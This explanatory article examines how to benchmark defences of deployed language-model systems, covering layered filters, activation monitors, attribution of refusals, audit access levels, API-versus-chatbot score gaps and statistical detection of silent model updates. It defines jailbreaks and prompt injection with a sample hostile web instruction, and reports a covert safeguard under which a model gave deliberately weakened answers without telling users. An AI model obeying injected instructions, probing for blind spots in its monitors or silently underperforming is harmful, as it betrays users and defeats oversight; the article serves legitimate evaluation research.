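# Benchmarking defences of AI systems whose parts are hidden and change over time

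## What is being compared, and why it became hard

Benchmarking a defence of an AI system means attacking the system under fixed conditions, counting how often the attacks succeed, and comparing that count with the count for another defence or for no defence. The systems are mostly chatbots and software agents that run on large language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to produce text. Developers do not want these systems to help with weapons, break into computers or give away a user's files, but some people try to make them do so. Those who buy, study or regulate the systems therefore have reason to ask which defences work.

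An AI system here means a model and everything its developer deploys around it, such as standing instructions, filters, tools and account monitoring. Developers publicly describe only part of the system, and they keep changing it. This layering is not new, and *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) traces it through OpenAI's safety reports. With GPT-4, OpenAI already combined measures inside the model with controls and monitoring around it, and with GPT-5 it described separate protections for user inputs, tool use and final outputs.

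### The path of one request

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives one of the fuller public accounts of what happens after a customer asks an assistant to read a folder of source code and repair a security flaw. It is the safety report for the most capable model the company had broadly deployed by that September.

Two people who type the same words may already receive different answers because of their accounts. OpenAI assesses accounts for risk and applies a stricter setting to those it considers higher risk, which makes the model refuse more borderline requests. Security professionals whom the company has vetted can get a looser setting.

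Filters then check the incoming text. At OpenAI, a fast classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) determines whether the conversation touches on biology and chemistry or on cybersecurity. If it does, a slower second model compares the content with a list of threats and blocks whatever the company doesn't allow. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, also checks text that the user never typed. According to its help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, stored memory, files, web search results and material from connected services can trigger its classifiers, as can the user's message.

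The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that comes before the customer's message, written by the developer or the business that runs the application. Written instructions like these can change behaviour a great deal. OpenAI ran simulated office tasks with and without a written policy on when the model must ask for approval. The policy reduced the rate of outcomes such as unauthorised payments or leaked data from 18.8% to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, but only from 3.4% to 3.0% for Astra.

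The model itself responds only at this point, and it has been trained to refuse some requests outright. In higher-risk uses of Astra, further classifiers monitor the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes to produce each word. If a pattern suggests that harmful text is coming, the system holds back the answer while a separate check clears or blocks it. For the repair job, the model also needs tools to open files, run commands and read the results. In Codex, OpenAI's coding product, a second model reviews certain commands before they run.

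OpenAI's two-stage monitor filters finished answers as well as prompts. Anthropic often has a less capable model answer a flagged request instead. OpenAI can also pause or end a conversation while the model is working if its monitor flags the model's reasoning or actions. Afterwards, OpenAI gives accounts that cross a risk threshold closer automated review, sometimes adds human review, and in serious cases bans them.

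An ordinary customer sees little of this:

| Stage | What the customer normally sees | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Account check | Nothing, until the developer restricts the account | The account's risk rating |
| Input filter | A refusal, or a notice that another model has answered | The threshold, and how close a passed request came to it |
| System prompt | Any instructions the customer wrote | Instructions the developer adds in its own applications |
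| Model | The model's name and its answer | Weights, activations and usually the full reasoning |
| Tools | Often the commands and their results | Checks on the material that comes back |
| Output filter | A refusal, or an answer that breaks off | Often, which check stepped in |
| Later monitoring | A pause, a warning or a ban, if one comes | Everything short of that |

Even a plain refusal can have more than one cause. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, a block by a classifier and a refusal by the model both reach the customer's software labelled "refusal". An additional field distinguishes them by naming the classifier that fired.

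Some defences leave no visible trace. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) describes one that Anthropic introduced with that model in June 2026. When a request concerned building cutting-edge language models, Fable 5 gave a deliberately weakened answer without notifying the user. *Behold Mythos!*, a news article from DeepLearning.AI, lists the methods Anthropic had named: altering the prompt, steering the model's activations, and retraining a small part of its weights. Anthropic estimated that the measure would affect about 0.03% of traffic, and disclosed it in a 319-page system card. Within about a day of the release, after heavy criticism from researchers, the company said it would make the safeguard visible. Before then, a tester who had not read the card could not have told whether a poor answer came from a defence or from a lack of skill.

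### The basic terms

A defence is any measure meant to stop an attacker from making the system misbehave, whether the developer trains it into the model or places it around the model. The activation classifiers just described are an example. A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a system to produce what its safeguards should refuse, such as a forbidden request written as a scene in a play. In a prompt injection, the hostile instruction is hidden in material the system reads, and it makes the system act against its user's intent. For example, a web page might contain a line telling a browsing assistant to send the user's files to a stranger.

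A threat model states what the attacker wants, knows and can do, and how much time and money they have. A short example is "one person with a paid account, a week to spare and no inside knowledge, who wants working malware". In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argued that without a threat model, a claim about a defence is either impossible or trivially easy to refute. For example, a claim that a defence stops attackers in general can be refuted by imagining one who can rewrite the model.

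An adaptive attack is one that the attacker designs or tunes against a particular defence. If a filter looks for strange strings of characters, the adaptive attacker writes in ordinary prose. How far this tuning can go depends on the attacker's access to the system. With black-box access, an attacker can only send inputs and see outputs, like someone who pays for a chatbot. With white-box access, an attacker can also inspect the model's weights and internal states, as a researcher can after downloading an open model.

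A test usually produces an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack goals, or of attempts, that a judge counts as successful. The judge may be a person, a program or another model. The rate by goals can differ widely from the rate by attempts. If a tester makes ten attempts at each of 100 goals, and 40 attempts succeed across 30 of the goals, the ASR is 30% by goals and 4% by attempts.

### How researchers tested defences of image classifiers

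Much of this vocabulary comes from work on programs that label pictures. From about 2013, researchers studied adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker designs to make such a program err, often through changes too small to matter to a person. The test was simple. A researcher took a known model and a standard set of test images, let an attack alter each image within a fixed limit, and reported the model's accuracy on the altered images.

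The limit on how much an attacker may alter an image could be stated exactly. For an image x with true label y, an altered image x′ counts as a successful attack on the classifier f if f labels it wrongly and D(x, x′) ≤ ε, where D measures the difference between the two images and ε is a small number. Under one common choice of D, no pixel may change by more than ε. Robustness can then be defined as the average, over the test images, of the largest error L(f(x′), y) that any permitted x′ can cause. Carlini and colleagues conceded that real attackers do not respect such limits, but defended the exercise because a model that fails under small changes will almost certainly fail under realistic ones.

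Other researchers could repeat such a result because the thing tested was a file. Carlini and colleagues urged anyone who proposed a defence to release the code and the exact model that produced the published figures. Without these, one team that re-examined the defences from a 2018 conference had spent five times as long rebuilding them as testing them. Carlini and colleagues also asked evaluators to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, which cryptographers call Kerckhoffs' principle. Under this principle, a designer may rely on a secret key, since a leaked key is easy to replace, but not on a secret design.

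Most of the proposed defences failed anyway, often soon after publication, because robustness depends on the worst permitted change, which usually can't be computed exactly. Researchers instead run the best attack they have and treat its result as an estimate, so a weak attack makes the defence look strong. Random testing is even weaker. If a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding the failure. Some defences stopped the standard attacks by disrupting the gradients, the signals that tell an attack program which way to change the image, but harmful images still existed within the limit. Attackers who understood this found those images another way. Open models and code allowed other people to find such mistakes but did not prevent them.

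### Why language models made the problem worse

In *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that research on attacks and defences has since lost ground. Javier Rando and Nicholas Carlini work at Anthropic, and their co-authors, Jie Zhang and Florian Tramèr, are at ETH Zurich. They argue from case studies, with no new measurements, that the problems have become harder to define, solve and evaluate.

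A wrong label on a picture is easy to recognise, but "harmful" text has no formal definition. Attacks are also no longer limited in the same way. An attacker on an image classifier might have been allowed to shift each pixel by up to 8/255 of its range, but a jailbreak may be any text, and an attacker who has the model's weights can retrain it. Some successful attacks also don't show that a defence is weak, for instance when a model repeats a harmful sentence that the attacker supplied.

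Without a limit on which attacks are allowed, defenders have no fixed set to prove a guarantee against, so they rely on measures such as filters and training against known attacks. Attackers also have trouble, because text changes in whole words rather than by small degrees, which makes gradients a poor guide. Rando and colleagues report that human experts still find stronger attacks than automated methods do, but the work they cite is from 2024 and may be going out of date. By September 2026, OpenAI had reported that automated searches found new jailbreaks of Astra, though those searches had access to the model's reasoning and internal safeguard policies, which outsiders do not.

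Scoring a defence now requires judging whether answers are harmful, and researchers often leave this to another language model. A defence whose filter resembles that model can score almost perfectly while missing the same harmful answers the model misses. A system that refuses every request would also score perfectly, even though it would be useless.

Rando and colleagues write that results have become harder to reproduce and compare, the part of their diagnosis that bears most directly on benchmarks. In earlier research, practitioners knew a model's architecture, training data and training method, and could state precisely what they were attacking. Many influential language models are now closed, and their developers update them without announcing it. Testers also face a whole system, with processing before and after the model, instead of a single model.

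Hiding a system's parts most weakens the evidence from failed attacks. A tester with black-box access can show that a defence fails by breaking it. If the tester does not break it, the defence may be sound, or the tester may have missed an attack that seeing inside the system would have suggested. Developers keep some details secret because they could help attackers. OpenAI's public account of Astra's safeguards, for example, summarises a longer internal report and omits such details. Rando and colleagues accept that complex, partly secret defences have protected users, but they object that the secrecy rules out rigorous, repeatable tests and is contrary to Kerckhoffs' principle.

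Silent updates also make the comparison harder. Developers patch their systems as new attacks appear, often without reporting it, so an attack that works in one paper may fail in the next for reasons unrelated to the defence the second paper proposes. Researchers then cannot confirm that a behaviour persists from one snapshot (a dated version of the model) to another. Rando and colleagues cite only a 2024 benchmark for the claim about silent updates and do not measure how often such updates happen.

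Developers' disclosures still make the claim believable. OpenAI asks its outside testers for records of their attacks so that it can reproduce and fix the weaknesses, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) states that the company has strengthened its cybersecurity safeguards with every launch since February. OpenAI also warns in the Astra system card that the scores shown for older models may come from later versions of those models and may differ from the scores at launch. OpenAI announced these changes, but Goldman mentions an episode closer to a silent change. Earlier in 2026, developers complained that Anthropic had quietly altered its coding tool, Claude Code, and made it worse.

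Defences are also harder to compare on systems than on models because a published figure may describe one layer of the system or all of them. Rando and colleagues would rather have researchers study narrow problems that can be stated formally. Anyone who still wants to compare defences on deployed systems fairly needs a benchmark that establishes what the testers attacked, how hard they attacked it, and what the score means.

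Two tests of Astra produced the same figure for different kinds of attack. In OpenAI's own test, the model refused 91.5% of a fixed set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, so 8.5% got through. In a test by Gray Swan, a company that probes AI systems for weaknesses, the estimated success rate of prompt injection attacks was 8.5%.

The system under test, meaning the exact configuration that a benchmark queries on a given date, differed between the two evaluations. OpenAI attacked the main model without its production safeguards, while Gray Swan attacked a version with safeguards switched on. The attacks also differed. OpenAI used prompts that attacker models had written to defeat earlier GPT models, and it notes that this partly explains why GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 59.0% on them. Gray Swan drew on 1,810 selected attacks from its 2026 competitions and allowed up to 15 attempts per scenario. Its 8.5%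 is the estimated chance that at least one of those 15 attempts succeeds, averaged over the behaviours it tested, whereas OpenAI's matching figure is a share of single prompts. If counted per attempt, Gray Swan's figure would be lower and the two would no longer match.

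## What hidden components do to a test result

Gray Swan's 8.5% attack success rate for Astra reflects everything that could have stopped an attack, from the model's training to the safeguards around it, so it can't be assigned to any single component. An outside tester can see that an attack failed, but usually not which component stopped it. This attribution problem affects every benchmark that compares defences on a deployed system.

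### Which component stopped the attack

The same refusal can come from the model, a filter, the system prompt or a restriction on the user's account, and anyone relying on the result needs to know which. A model that has learned to refuse will probably refuse in other products too. If a filter blocked the request, the same model may comply wherever the developer runs it without that filter. A business that replaces the system prompt with its own loses any protection the original provided. If the refusal came from an account restriction, the tester learns little about how the system would respond to a user without one.

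A successful attack is easier to interpret than a failed one because it has passed every component. A single component is enough to stop an attack, so when an attack fails, the output looks the same whether the other components would also have stopped it or were useless.

Testing can also change the system under test. At OpenAI, a thousand attacks from one account may move that account into the stricter setting for higher-risk users. A second defence tested from the same account may then score better than the first only because the account now gets more refusals.

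Outsiders can sometimes query a component by itself. OpenAI offers a moderation classifier separately from its models, and *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) used it to approximate what ChatGPT users experience. The study sent Wikipedia text to the classifier and to a GPT model, and counted a page as flagged if either one flagged it. Querying them separately shows which one flagged a page, but an outsider cannot confirm that ChatGPT combines the same parts in the same way.

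### Two wrappers and one hidden filter

A wrapper defence is one that an outside researcher or customer adds around a system they do not control. Suppose a researcher compares how well two wrappers, A and B, protect a chatbot against 1,000 attacks. The researcher does not know that the provider already runs a filter that stops 800 of them.

On its own, wrapper A stops 600 of the 1,000 attacks, but only 20 of the 200 that pass the provider's filter. Wrapper B stops only 300 of the 1,000, but 150 of the same 200. If every attack that nothing stops succeeds, the attack success rate on the live system is 18% with A and 5% with B, so B is the better defence there. On a model without the provider's filter, A is better because the success rate is 40% with A and 70% with B.

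The reversal occurs because the filter would have stopped 580 of the 600 attacks that A stops. This could happen if both screen for the same obviously dangerous words. The success rate on the live system is p × m, where p is the share of attacks that pass the hidden filter and m is the share of those that the wrapper misses. For A this is 0.20 × 0.90 = 0.18, and for B it is 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05. A wrapper's score on an unfiltered model does not determine m, because it does not show which attacks the wrapper and the filter both stop.

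Each ranking is correct for a different kind of user. A customer of the live chatbot should choose B, and someone who runs an open model with no filter should choose A. Publishing either ranking as a general fact about the two wrappers would be a mistake.

The provider can reverse the live ranking without changing either wrapper. Suppose it relaxes the filter after complaints about needless refusals, and half of the 800 attacks it used to block now pass. If these 400 are typical of the 800, A stops 290 of them and B stops 75. In total, 290 attacks now get through with A and 375 with B, so A ranks first. If n more attacks pass the filter, A lets through 180 + 0.275n and B lets through 50 + 0.8125n. The ranking changes when n is about 242, where the filter's own block rate has fallen from 80% to about 56%.

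A change is harder to notice when a retrained filter still stops 800 attacks, but not the same 800. Suppose the 200 that now pass are all attacks it used to stop, and that A catches 180 of them while B catches 40.

| Provider's filter | Success with no wrapper | Success with A | Success with B | Better wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, stops 800 | 20% | 18% | 5% | B |
| Relaxed, stops 400 | 60% | 29% | 37.5% | A |
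| Retrained, stops a different 800 | 20% | 2% | 16% | A |
| None | 100% | 40% | 70% | A |

The success rate without a wrapper is 20% both before and after the retraining, so a researcher who watched only that figure for signs of a silent update would conclude that nothing had changed.

The researcher still needs that figure. With A in place, 820 of the 1,000 attacks fail, and someone who tested only the protected system might credit A with an 82% block rate. A run without the wrapper shows that 800 would have failed anyway, so A adds only two percentage points. That run does not show how the wrappers would rank after the next update, or separate the filter's share of the 800 from the model's own refusals, which the example leaves out for simplicity. A real wrapper that rewrites the user's prompt may also change what the provider's filter catches.

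### What an outside test can establish

A successful attack proves a weakness only on that day, for that account and configuration. Failed attacks alone don't prove that a system is secure, because without further assumptions, no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black-box system (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024, *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*).

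A tester can estimate an upper limit on the success rate of attacks by assuming that the tested attacks are a random sample from a defined population. If 1,000 such attacks all fail, the success rate in that population is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence, because a rate of 0.3% would produce 1,000 straight failures only about 5% of the time (0.997^1,000 ≈ 0.05). This limit does not apply to an adaptive attacker, who does not choose attacks at random and will look for one outside that population. A hidden filter weakens the evidence further. If the filter stopped all 1,000 attacks before they reached the model, the test provides no evidence of how the model would respond to an attack that the filter does not recognise.

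Cen and Alur (2024) express this asymmetry as a hypothesis test in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*. They write f for the system and g(f) for a measure that is zero or less when the system meets a requirement. For a limit on worst-case harm, the measure is

g(f) = max ℓ(f(x), x) − η,

where the maximum runs over all inputs x in a set S, ℓ measures the harm in the answer f(x), and η is the most harm the requirement allows. An auditor who begins by presuming that the system complies can overturn the presumption with a single input whose answer exceeds η. Harmless answers only leave the presumption standing, however many the auditor collects, unless S is small enough to test completely. A fixed list of 1,000 attacks is that small, at least if the system answers the same way each time. The set of all possible jailbreaks is not.

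Cen and Alur add that the starting presumption affects what a provider will disclose. If regulators presume that a system complies, the provider has no incentive to give auditors more evidence, but if they presume that it does not, the provider has to supply enough to convince them.

### What more access adds

Casper and colleagues take their levels of access from software testing. They place grey-box access between black-box and white-box access. It gives a tester limited information about a system's inner workings. Their main example is output probabilities, which a language model assigns to each possible next word.

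With these probabilities, a tester can see whether a refusal was nearly certain or a close call, and can adjust a prompt step by step to make refusal less likely. A plain-text answer gives no such guidance. However, the probabilities describe only the model. If a separate filter stops the request before the model runs, the tester gets none, and the filter's own score remains hidden.

Casper and colleagues do not treat component logs as a separate level of access, but logs would remove a limitation they describe. With black-box access, a tester cannot study an input or output filter separately from the rest of the system. With a log that names the component behind each refusal, the tester could attribute the 800 blocked attacks in the example to the provider's filter. Anthropic provides a small public version of such a log in the field that names the classifier that fired. Even a complete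 log records only what happened, so if the filter acts first, the tester cannot tell from the log whether the model would have refused the same 800 attacks.

A tester can find that out by switching the filter off and running the attacks again. The levels that Casper and colleagues define don't include this ability either, but it is the most direct way to address the attribution problem. With one filter and one wrapper, four runs are enough: neither, the filter alone, the wrapper alone, and both together. Each further component doubles the number of combinations, so a system with five components has 32. OpenAI carried out one such run itself when it tested Astra without its production safeguards. Outside testers can do the same only if the developer cooperates.

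White-box access allows a tester to work on the model directly. Casper and colleagues list several uses:

- Gradients can guide the search for attacks.
- Further training on a small number of examples can bring back harmful abilities that earlier safety training only suppressed.
- Inspection of the model's internal states can provide evidence that a failure is absent, which queries alone cannot do.

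Their example of the last use is a chatbot that might flatter its users' politics. Black-box testers can only look for flattery in conversations they collect. Testers with white-box access can also check whether a classifier can predict from the model's internal states if a user is liberal or conservative. If no classifier can, that is stronger evidence that the model will not adjust its answers to the user's politics. Casper and colleagues concede that these methods are imperfect and that nobody yet knows how to analyse large models thoroughly.

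They also argue that white-box work helps test systems that attackers can only access as black boxes. By early 2024, researchers had produced several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by developing them on open models and then trying them on the closed ones. For today's layered systems, access to the main model's weights would solve only part of the problem, because it would not give a tester any more information about the other components, such as the filters.

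Casper and colleagues use the term "outside-the-box access" for access to documents and background knowledge, such as source code, training data, deployment details and the results of internal tests. With a plan of the system's filters and the order in which they act, a tester would know which parts to attack. Developers worry that wider access will leak their models or trade secrets. Casper and colleagues propose that developers run auditors' programs on their own servers without handing over the weights, or admit auditors to secure on-site rooms under confidentiality agreements.

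### The case for black-box tests

Cen and Alur take a more favourable view of black-box access and argue that auditors should have it as a minimum. They compare it with access to the training data, the training procedure, or the model's "skeleton" (its architecture and the connections between its parts, without the learned weights). None of these determines what the finished system will do, because developers can train models that behave quite differently from the same data or on the same architecture, whereas querying the finished system produces evidence about that system. They compare a black-box audit to a crash test, and an audit with access to the weights to a crash test in which the auditor can also inspect every part of the car.

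Black-box tests also have practical advantages. They expose fewer secrets and cost less. The same test works on systems with different internals and keeps working after a provider changes its architecture, which a benchmark needs if it is to include systems whose makers will not open them.

Cen and Alur work through the case of New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in 2023 and requires bias audits of hiring software. Auditors calculate how often a tool selects candidates from different groups. Queries can estimate these rates well, whichever component produced them. Security tests are meant to find the worst case, which an opponent gets to choose. The argument that black-box access is sufficient is therefore stronger for average behaviour than for resistance to attack.

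The two papers are compatible on most points. Cen and Alur state that black-box access is not always enough, and the white-box access that Casper and colleagues recommend includes sending queries. In the wrapper example, a black-box test correctly finds that B does better on the live system, by 5% to 18%. A published score from such a test can be sound for comparing live systems but useless for learning that A would do better without the filter. To learn that, the researcher needs a way to remove the filter or an unfiltered copy of the model.

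Casper and colleagues worry most that weak audits will create false trust, and that black-box access will become the norm because developers prefer it. Cen and Alur worry more that broad access could weaken a company's competitive position or help attackers find vulnerabilities, and they consider access to the entire development process often unnecessary.

Cen and Alur also claim that the results of black-box audits are "guaranteed to be faithful" to a system's behaviour in practice. This holds only if the auditor queries the same configuration that users get, and Cen and Alur list that guarantee among the problems still to solve. Several studies from 2026 show how easily a tester can end up with a different configuration.

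### The same model by two routes

Most language models are available to the public both through a consumer product, such as the ChatGPT website, and through an application programming interface (API), which software uses to send requests. Researchers usually test through the API because it is easier to automate. The consumer product may add its own system prompt, moderation, memory and search.

In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) compared one OpenAI model, GPT-5.3 Instant, on the ChatGPT website and through the API. They tested both with web search on and off, asked 401 multiple-choice questions three times in each condition, and collected all 4,812 responses within one week. The questions included 198 from BBQ, a test of social bias, and 203 from SafetyBench, a test of safety knowledge and judgement. The table gives the share of correct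 answers and the share of questions on which the three runs did not all give the same answer.

| Test and search setting | Correct, API | Correct, website | Runs disagree, API | Runs disagree, website |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ, search off | 81.9% | 79.1% | 13.1% | 14.7% |
| BBQ, search on | 77.8% | 75.9% | 19.2% | 21.2% |
| SafetyBench, search off | 88.5% | 85.9% | 6.4% | 12.3% |
| SafetyBench, search on | 80.6% | 84.4% | 12.8% | 8.4% |

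With search off, the API scored almost three points higher than the website on both SafetyBench and BBQ, but with search on, the website scored nearly four points higher on SafetyBench. The differences between routes were statistically significant on SafetyBench but not on BBQ. A tester who had run SafetyBench through only one route, with one search setting, could not have predicted which route would score higher in the other setting.

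Some of the variation is random. On BBQ with search off, two API runs of the same question disagreed 8.9% of the time, and two website runs disagreed 10% of the time. An API run and a website run disagreed 13% of the time, so the difference in route accounts for only part of that 13%.

The model refused to answer only six times, on four BBQ questions, and it refused three of those four in only one of three runs. Encarnación and colleagues conclude that a guardrail is functionally useless if a user can get past it by asking again. Six refusals to quiz questions are weak evidence for that claim, but they show why a benchmark should repeat each attempt.

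The study shows that a safety score from the API is not a reliable substitute for testing the consumer product, even when the model has the same name. It covered one model family and used no attacks, so it does not show how far attack success rates differ between routes.

A larger comparison suggests that the problem extends beyond OpenAI. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, tested seven systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on nine benchmarks. They sent each question through the API and the chatbot interface within seconds of each other, so an update between the two was unlikely to explain a difference. API scores were 3.4 percentage points higher on average. The API and chatbot rankings of the seven systems had an average correlation of only 0.52, where 1 would mean the same order.

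Some pairs swapped ranks, as the two wrappers do in the invented example. On BBQ, GPT 5.4 Thinking beat GPT 5.3 Instant through the API by 92.8% to 91.5%, but lost to it on the website by 90.8% to 93.9%. Rankings carried over worst where scores were close together. The correlation was 0.11 on a general knowledge test where every system scored between about 92% and 96%, and 0.96 on a test whose scores ran from 12% to 63%. A large lead on one route is therefore more likely to hold on the other than a lead of a point or two.

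Wang and colleagues then tried to make the API behave like the website. Adding publicly circulated system prompts reduced the average size of the accuracy gap from 6.5 points to 6.4. Changing the randomness settings had no significant effect, and changing the amount of reasoning explained little of the gap. The rest may come from components that outsiders cannot set, or from a different version of the model, since Wang and colleagues could not verify that the website and the API served the same one.

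No fixed correction can convert a model's API score into a score for its consumer product, because the direction of the difference varies. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, collected 57,000 responses from four products and found more flattery and needless agreement in the consumer versions overall. But DeepSeek reversed this pattern on one measure, siding with both parties to the same quarrel in 43% of cases on its website and 82.3% through the API. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) scored how far models endorsed a pseudo-scientific claim. GPT-4.1 scored 34.7 through the API and 12.6 on the web, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 15.0 and 35.7.

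Protective behaviour can differ much more between a model's chat and API versions than quiz accuracy does. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), which tested how chatbots respond to harmful conversations, found that the ChatGPT version of GPT-4o referred users to help 40 times as often as the API version. For GPT-5, the overall difference in behaviour was smaller, and the chat version did worse. *Dual Standards* (Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to comparing safeguards. It sent sensitive statements to Gemini and ChatGPT through both chat and API and found systematic differences in moderation. *There is No War in Ba Sing Se* (2026), by the same group, analysed over 700,000 replies from 15 models and found that moderation also varied substantially with the location the questions were sent from.

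The right route for a benchmark depends on who will rely on the score. A company that builds its own application on the API, and adds a wrapper to it, should test through the API. A claim about what the public can extract from a chatbot should be tested on the public product. Such tests are slow, and Wang and colleagues warn that terms of service may forbid automated use. They limited themselves to 150 queries every three hours to avoid straining the providers' systems or triggering their bot detection. At that rate, the 1,000 attacks in the wrapper example would take about 20 hours. Comparing A, B and no wrapper would take about 60 hours, and the provider could change the system in that time.

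## Finding out whether the system has changed

A comparison that takes 60 hours is fair only if the system stays the same throughout. A tester can check for a change by comparing answers collected at the start with answers collected at the end. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats this task as a two-sample test, a statistical method for deciding whether two sets of observations come from the same source.

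Let P(y | x) be the probability that the system gives answer y to prompt x on the first date, and Q(y | x) the same probability on the second. The tester only sees a sample of answers from each date, and uses them to decide between two hypotheses:

H₀: P(y | x) = Q(y | x) for every prompt x in the test and every answer y

H₁: P and Q differ for at least one of the prompts

The same test can compare two systems on one date. P might describe a copy of an open model on the tester's own computer, and Q might describe a paid service advertised as offering that model.

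The tester chooses a significance level α, which is the risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed. The power of the test is its chance of detecting a real change. With α = 0.05, testing an unchanged system every hour would produce about 438 false alarms a year, so continuous monitoring needs a stricter rule.

### Why identical requests get different answers

Comparing one answer from each date would not work, because an unchanged system often answers the same request in different ways. A language model gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a score z, and the software converts the scores into probabilities:

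pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

T is the temperature, which controls how random the choice of token is. At a temperature of 1, the software draws a token at random according to the model's own probabilities. As T approaches 0, it almost always picks the token with the highest score.

A model's output can vary even at temperature zero. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) reports that a model can produce different text for the same prompt depending on whether the server processes the prompt alone or with other requests, and that this effect can invalidate benchmarks that don't account for it.

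The cause is rounding. Suppose a computer keeps four significant digits and has to add 1,000, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 1,000, it rounds 1,000.4 down to 1,000 after each addition. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1,000.8 and rounds that up to 1,001. Real chips keep more digits but make the same kind of error. When two tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny rounding difference can change which one ranks first, and the rest of the answer then builds on a different token.

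Servers process requests from many customers in batches. The batch size changes with traffic, and it affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, quotes researchers at the company Thinking Machines Lab who identified this as the main reason the same input can give different outputs. A fixed random seed does not solve the problem because it controls only the random draws, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains.

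Thinking Machines Lab wrote replacement routines whose results do not depend on the batch. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), these gave identical outputs in 1,000 runs of a small open model, but the basic version reduced the server's throughput by about 61.5%. Outside testers usually have to average over the variation.

### Log-probability tracking

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, developed a cheap way to do this. A log-probability is the logarithm of the probability that a model gives a token, so a probability of 50% becomes about −0.69. Some APIs return these values for the 5 to 20 likeliest tokens, which is a form of grey-box access. The method has six steps:

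1. Send the single letter "x" and request one token of output, with the log-probabilities of the likeliest tokens.
2. Repeat the request N times in each of the two periods. The main experiments used N = 10.
3. List every token that appears in any response. Where a response lacks one of them, fill in the lowest log-probability in that response, because the missing token cannot have been likelier than that.
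4. Calculate each token's average log-probability in each period, āᵢ⁽¹⁾ and āᵢ⁽²⁾.
5. Average the absolute differences over all n tokens: S = (1/n) Σᵢ |āᵢ⁽¹⁾ − āᵢ⁽²⁾|.
6. Pool the 2N responses, split them at random into two groups of N, and calculate S again. Do this many times. The p-value is the share of random splits with an S at least as large as the real one.

For example, suppose three tokens average −0.50, −1.20 and −2.90 in the first period and −0.52, −1.10 and −2.99 in the second. The absolute differences are 0.02, 0.10 and 0.09, so their mean, S, is 0.07. If 8 of 1,000 random splits give an S of at least 0.07, the p-value is 0.008, and the tester concludes that something has changed.

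A single-letter prompt works because most modifications alter nearly all of a model's weights, which slightly shifts its response to almost any prompt. Longer prompts, of about 33 tokens, improved accuracy by only about one percentage point.

To measure that accuracy, Chauvin and colleagues made 58 altered versions of each of five small open models by training them further, removing some of the weights, or adding random noise. They compared their method with the test by Gao and colleagues and with one that uses 100 algebra questions from MMLU, a widely used knowledge test. The AUC in the table is the chance that a changed model gets a higher test statistic than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

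| Method | AUC (95% interval) | Cost of hourly monitoring for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | $146 |

The costs assume the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. At those prices, $0.14 pays for one short request an hour, so collecting ten new samples takes ten hours. The intervals for the top two methods overlap, so the saving is more certain than the gain in accuracy. Log-probability tracking had a clear advantage on some small changes, though. It reached an AUC of 0.9 when about 0.1% of the weights were missing, while the algebra questions reached it only when about 6% were missing, and model equality testing only when half were. All three methods had trouble detecting LoRA, a form of retraining that changes the weights much less than full retraining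 does.

### What monitoring found on live services

Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 endpoints, each a single model served by a single provider, every hour for over four months. The endpoints came from ten providers. They compared neighbouring 24-hour windows and flagged a change only when S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Of these changes, 34 were on open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights. Customers might expect those models to be especially stable.

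The sample's lean towards open models does not fully explain the imbalance. OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft's Azure had 37 of the endpoints and three of the changes, or about 0.3 changes per endpoint per year. The other seven providers had about 1.1. None of OpenAI's 19 endpoints triggered an alarm, although the alarm rule was so strict that it would miss small changes.

The changes remain "suspected" because Chauvin and colleagues had no record to check them against. They wrote to four providers about earlier alarms. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. The other two did not answer. Some alarms may also reflect trivial changes. On one endpoint, the probabilities stayed the same while the text of the tokens changed, probably because of a superficial change in how the software splits text into tokens.

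The method also works only if the provider chooses to return log-probabilities and accept one-token requests. Only 164 of the 710 endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models, returned log-probabilities. In September 2025, OpenAI began to reject requests for fewer than 16 tokens from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which made the one-token test impossible there. OpenAI's own API still accepted such requests.

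### Comparing a service with a reference copy

Model equality testing needs only the text of the answers. In their main simulations, Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts, each the beginning of a Wikipedia passage, and collected an average of ten continuations per prompt from each source. They measured the similarity k of two answers to the same prompt by counting the positions at which both have the same token. The test statistic is

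average k within sample 1 + average k within sample 2 − 2 × (average k between the samples).

If both samples come from the same source, answers are as similar between the samples as within them, so the result is close to zero. A larger value suggests that the sources differ.

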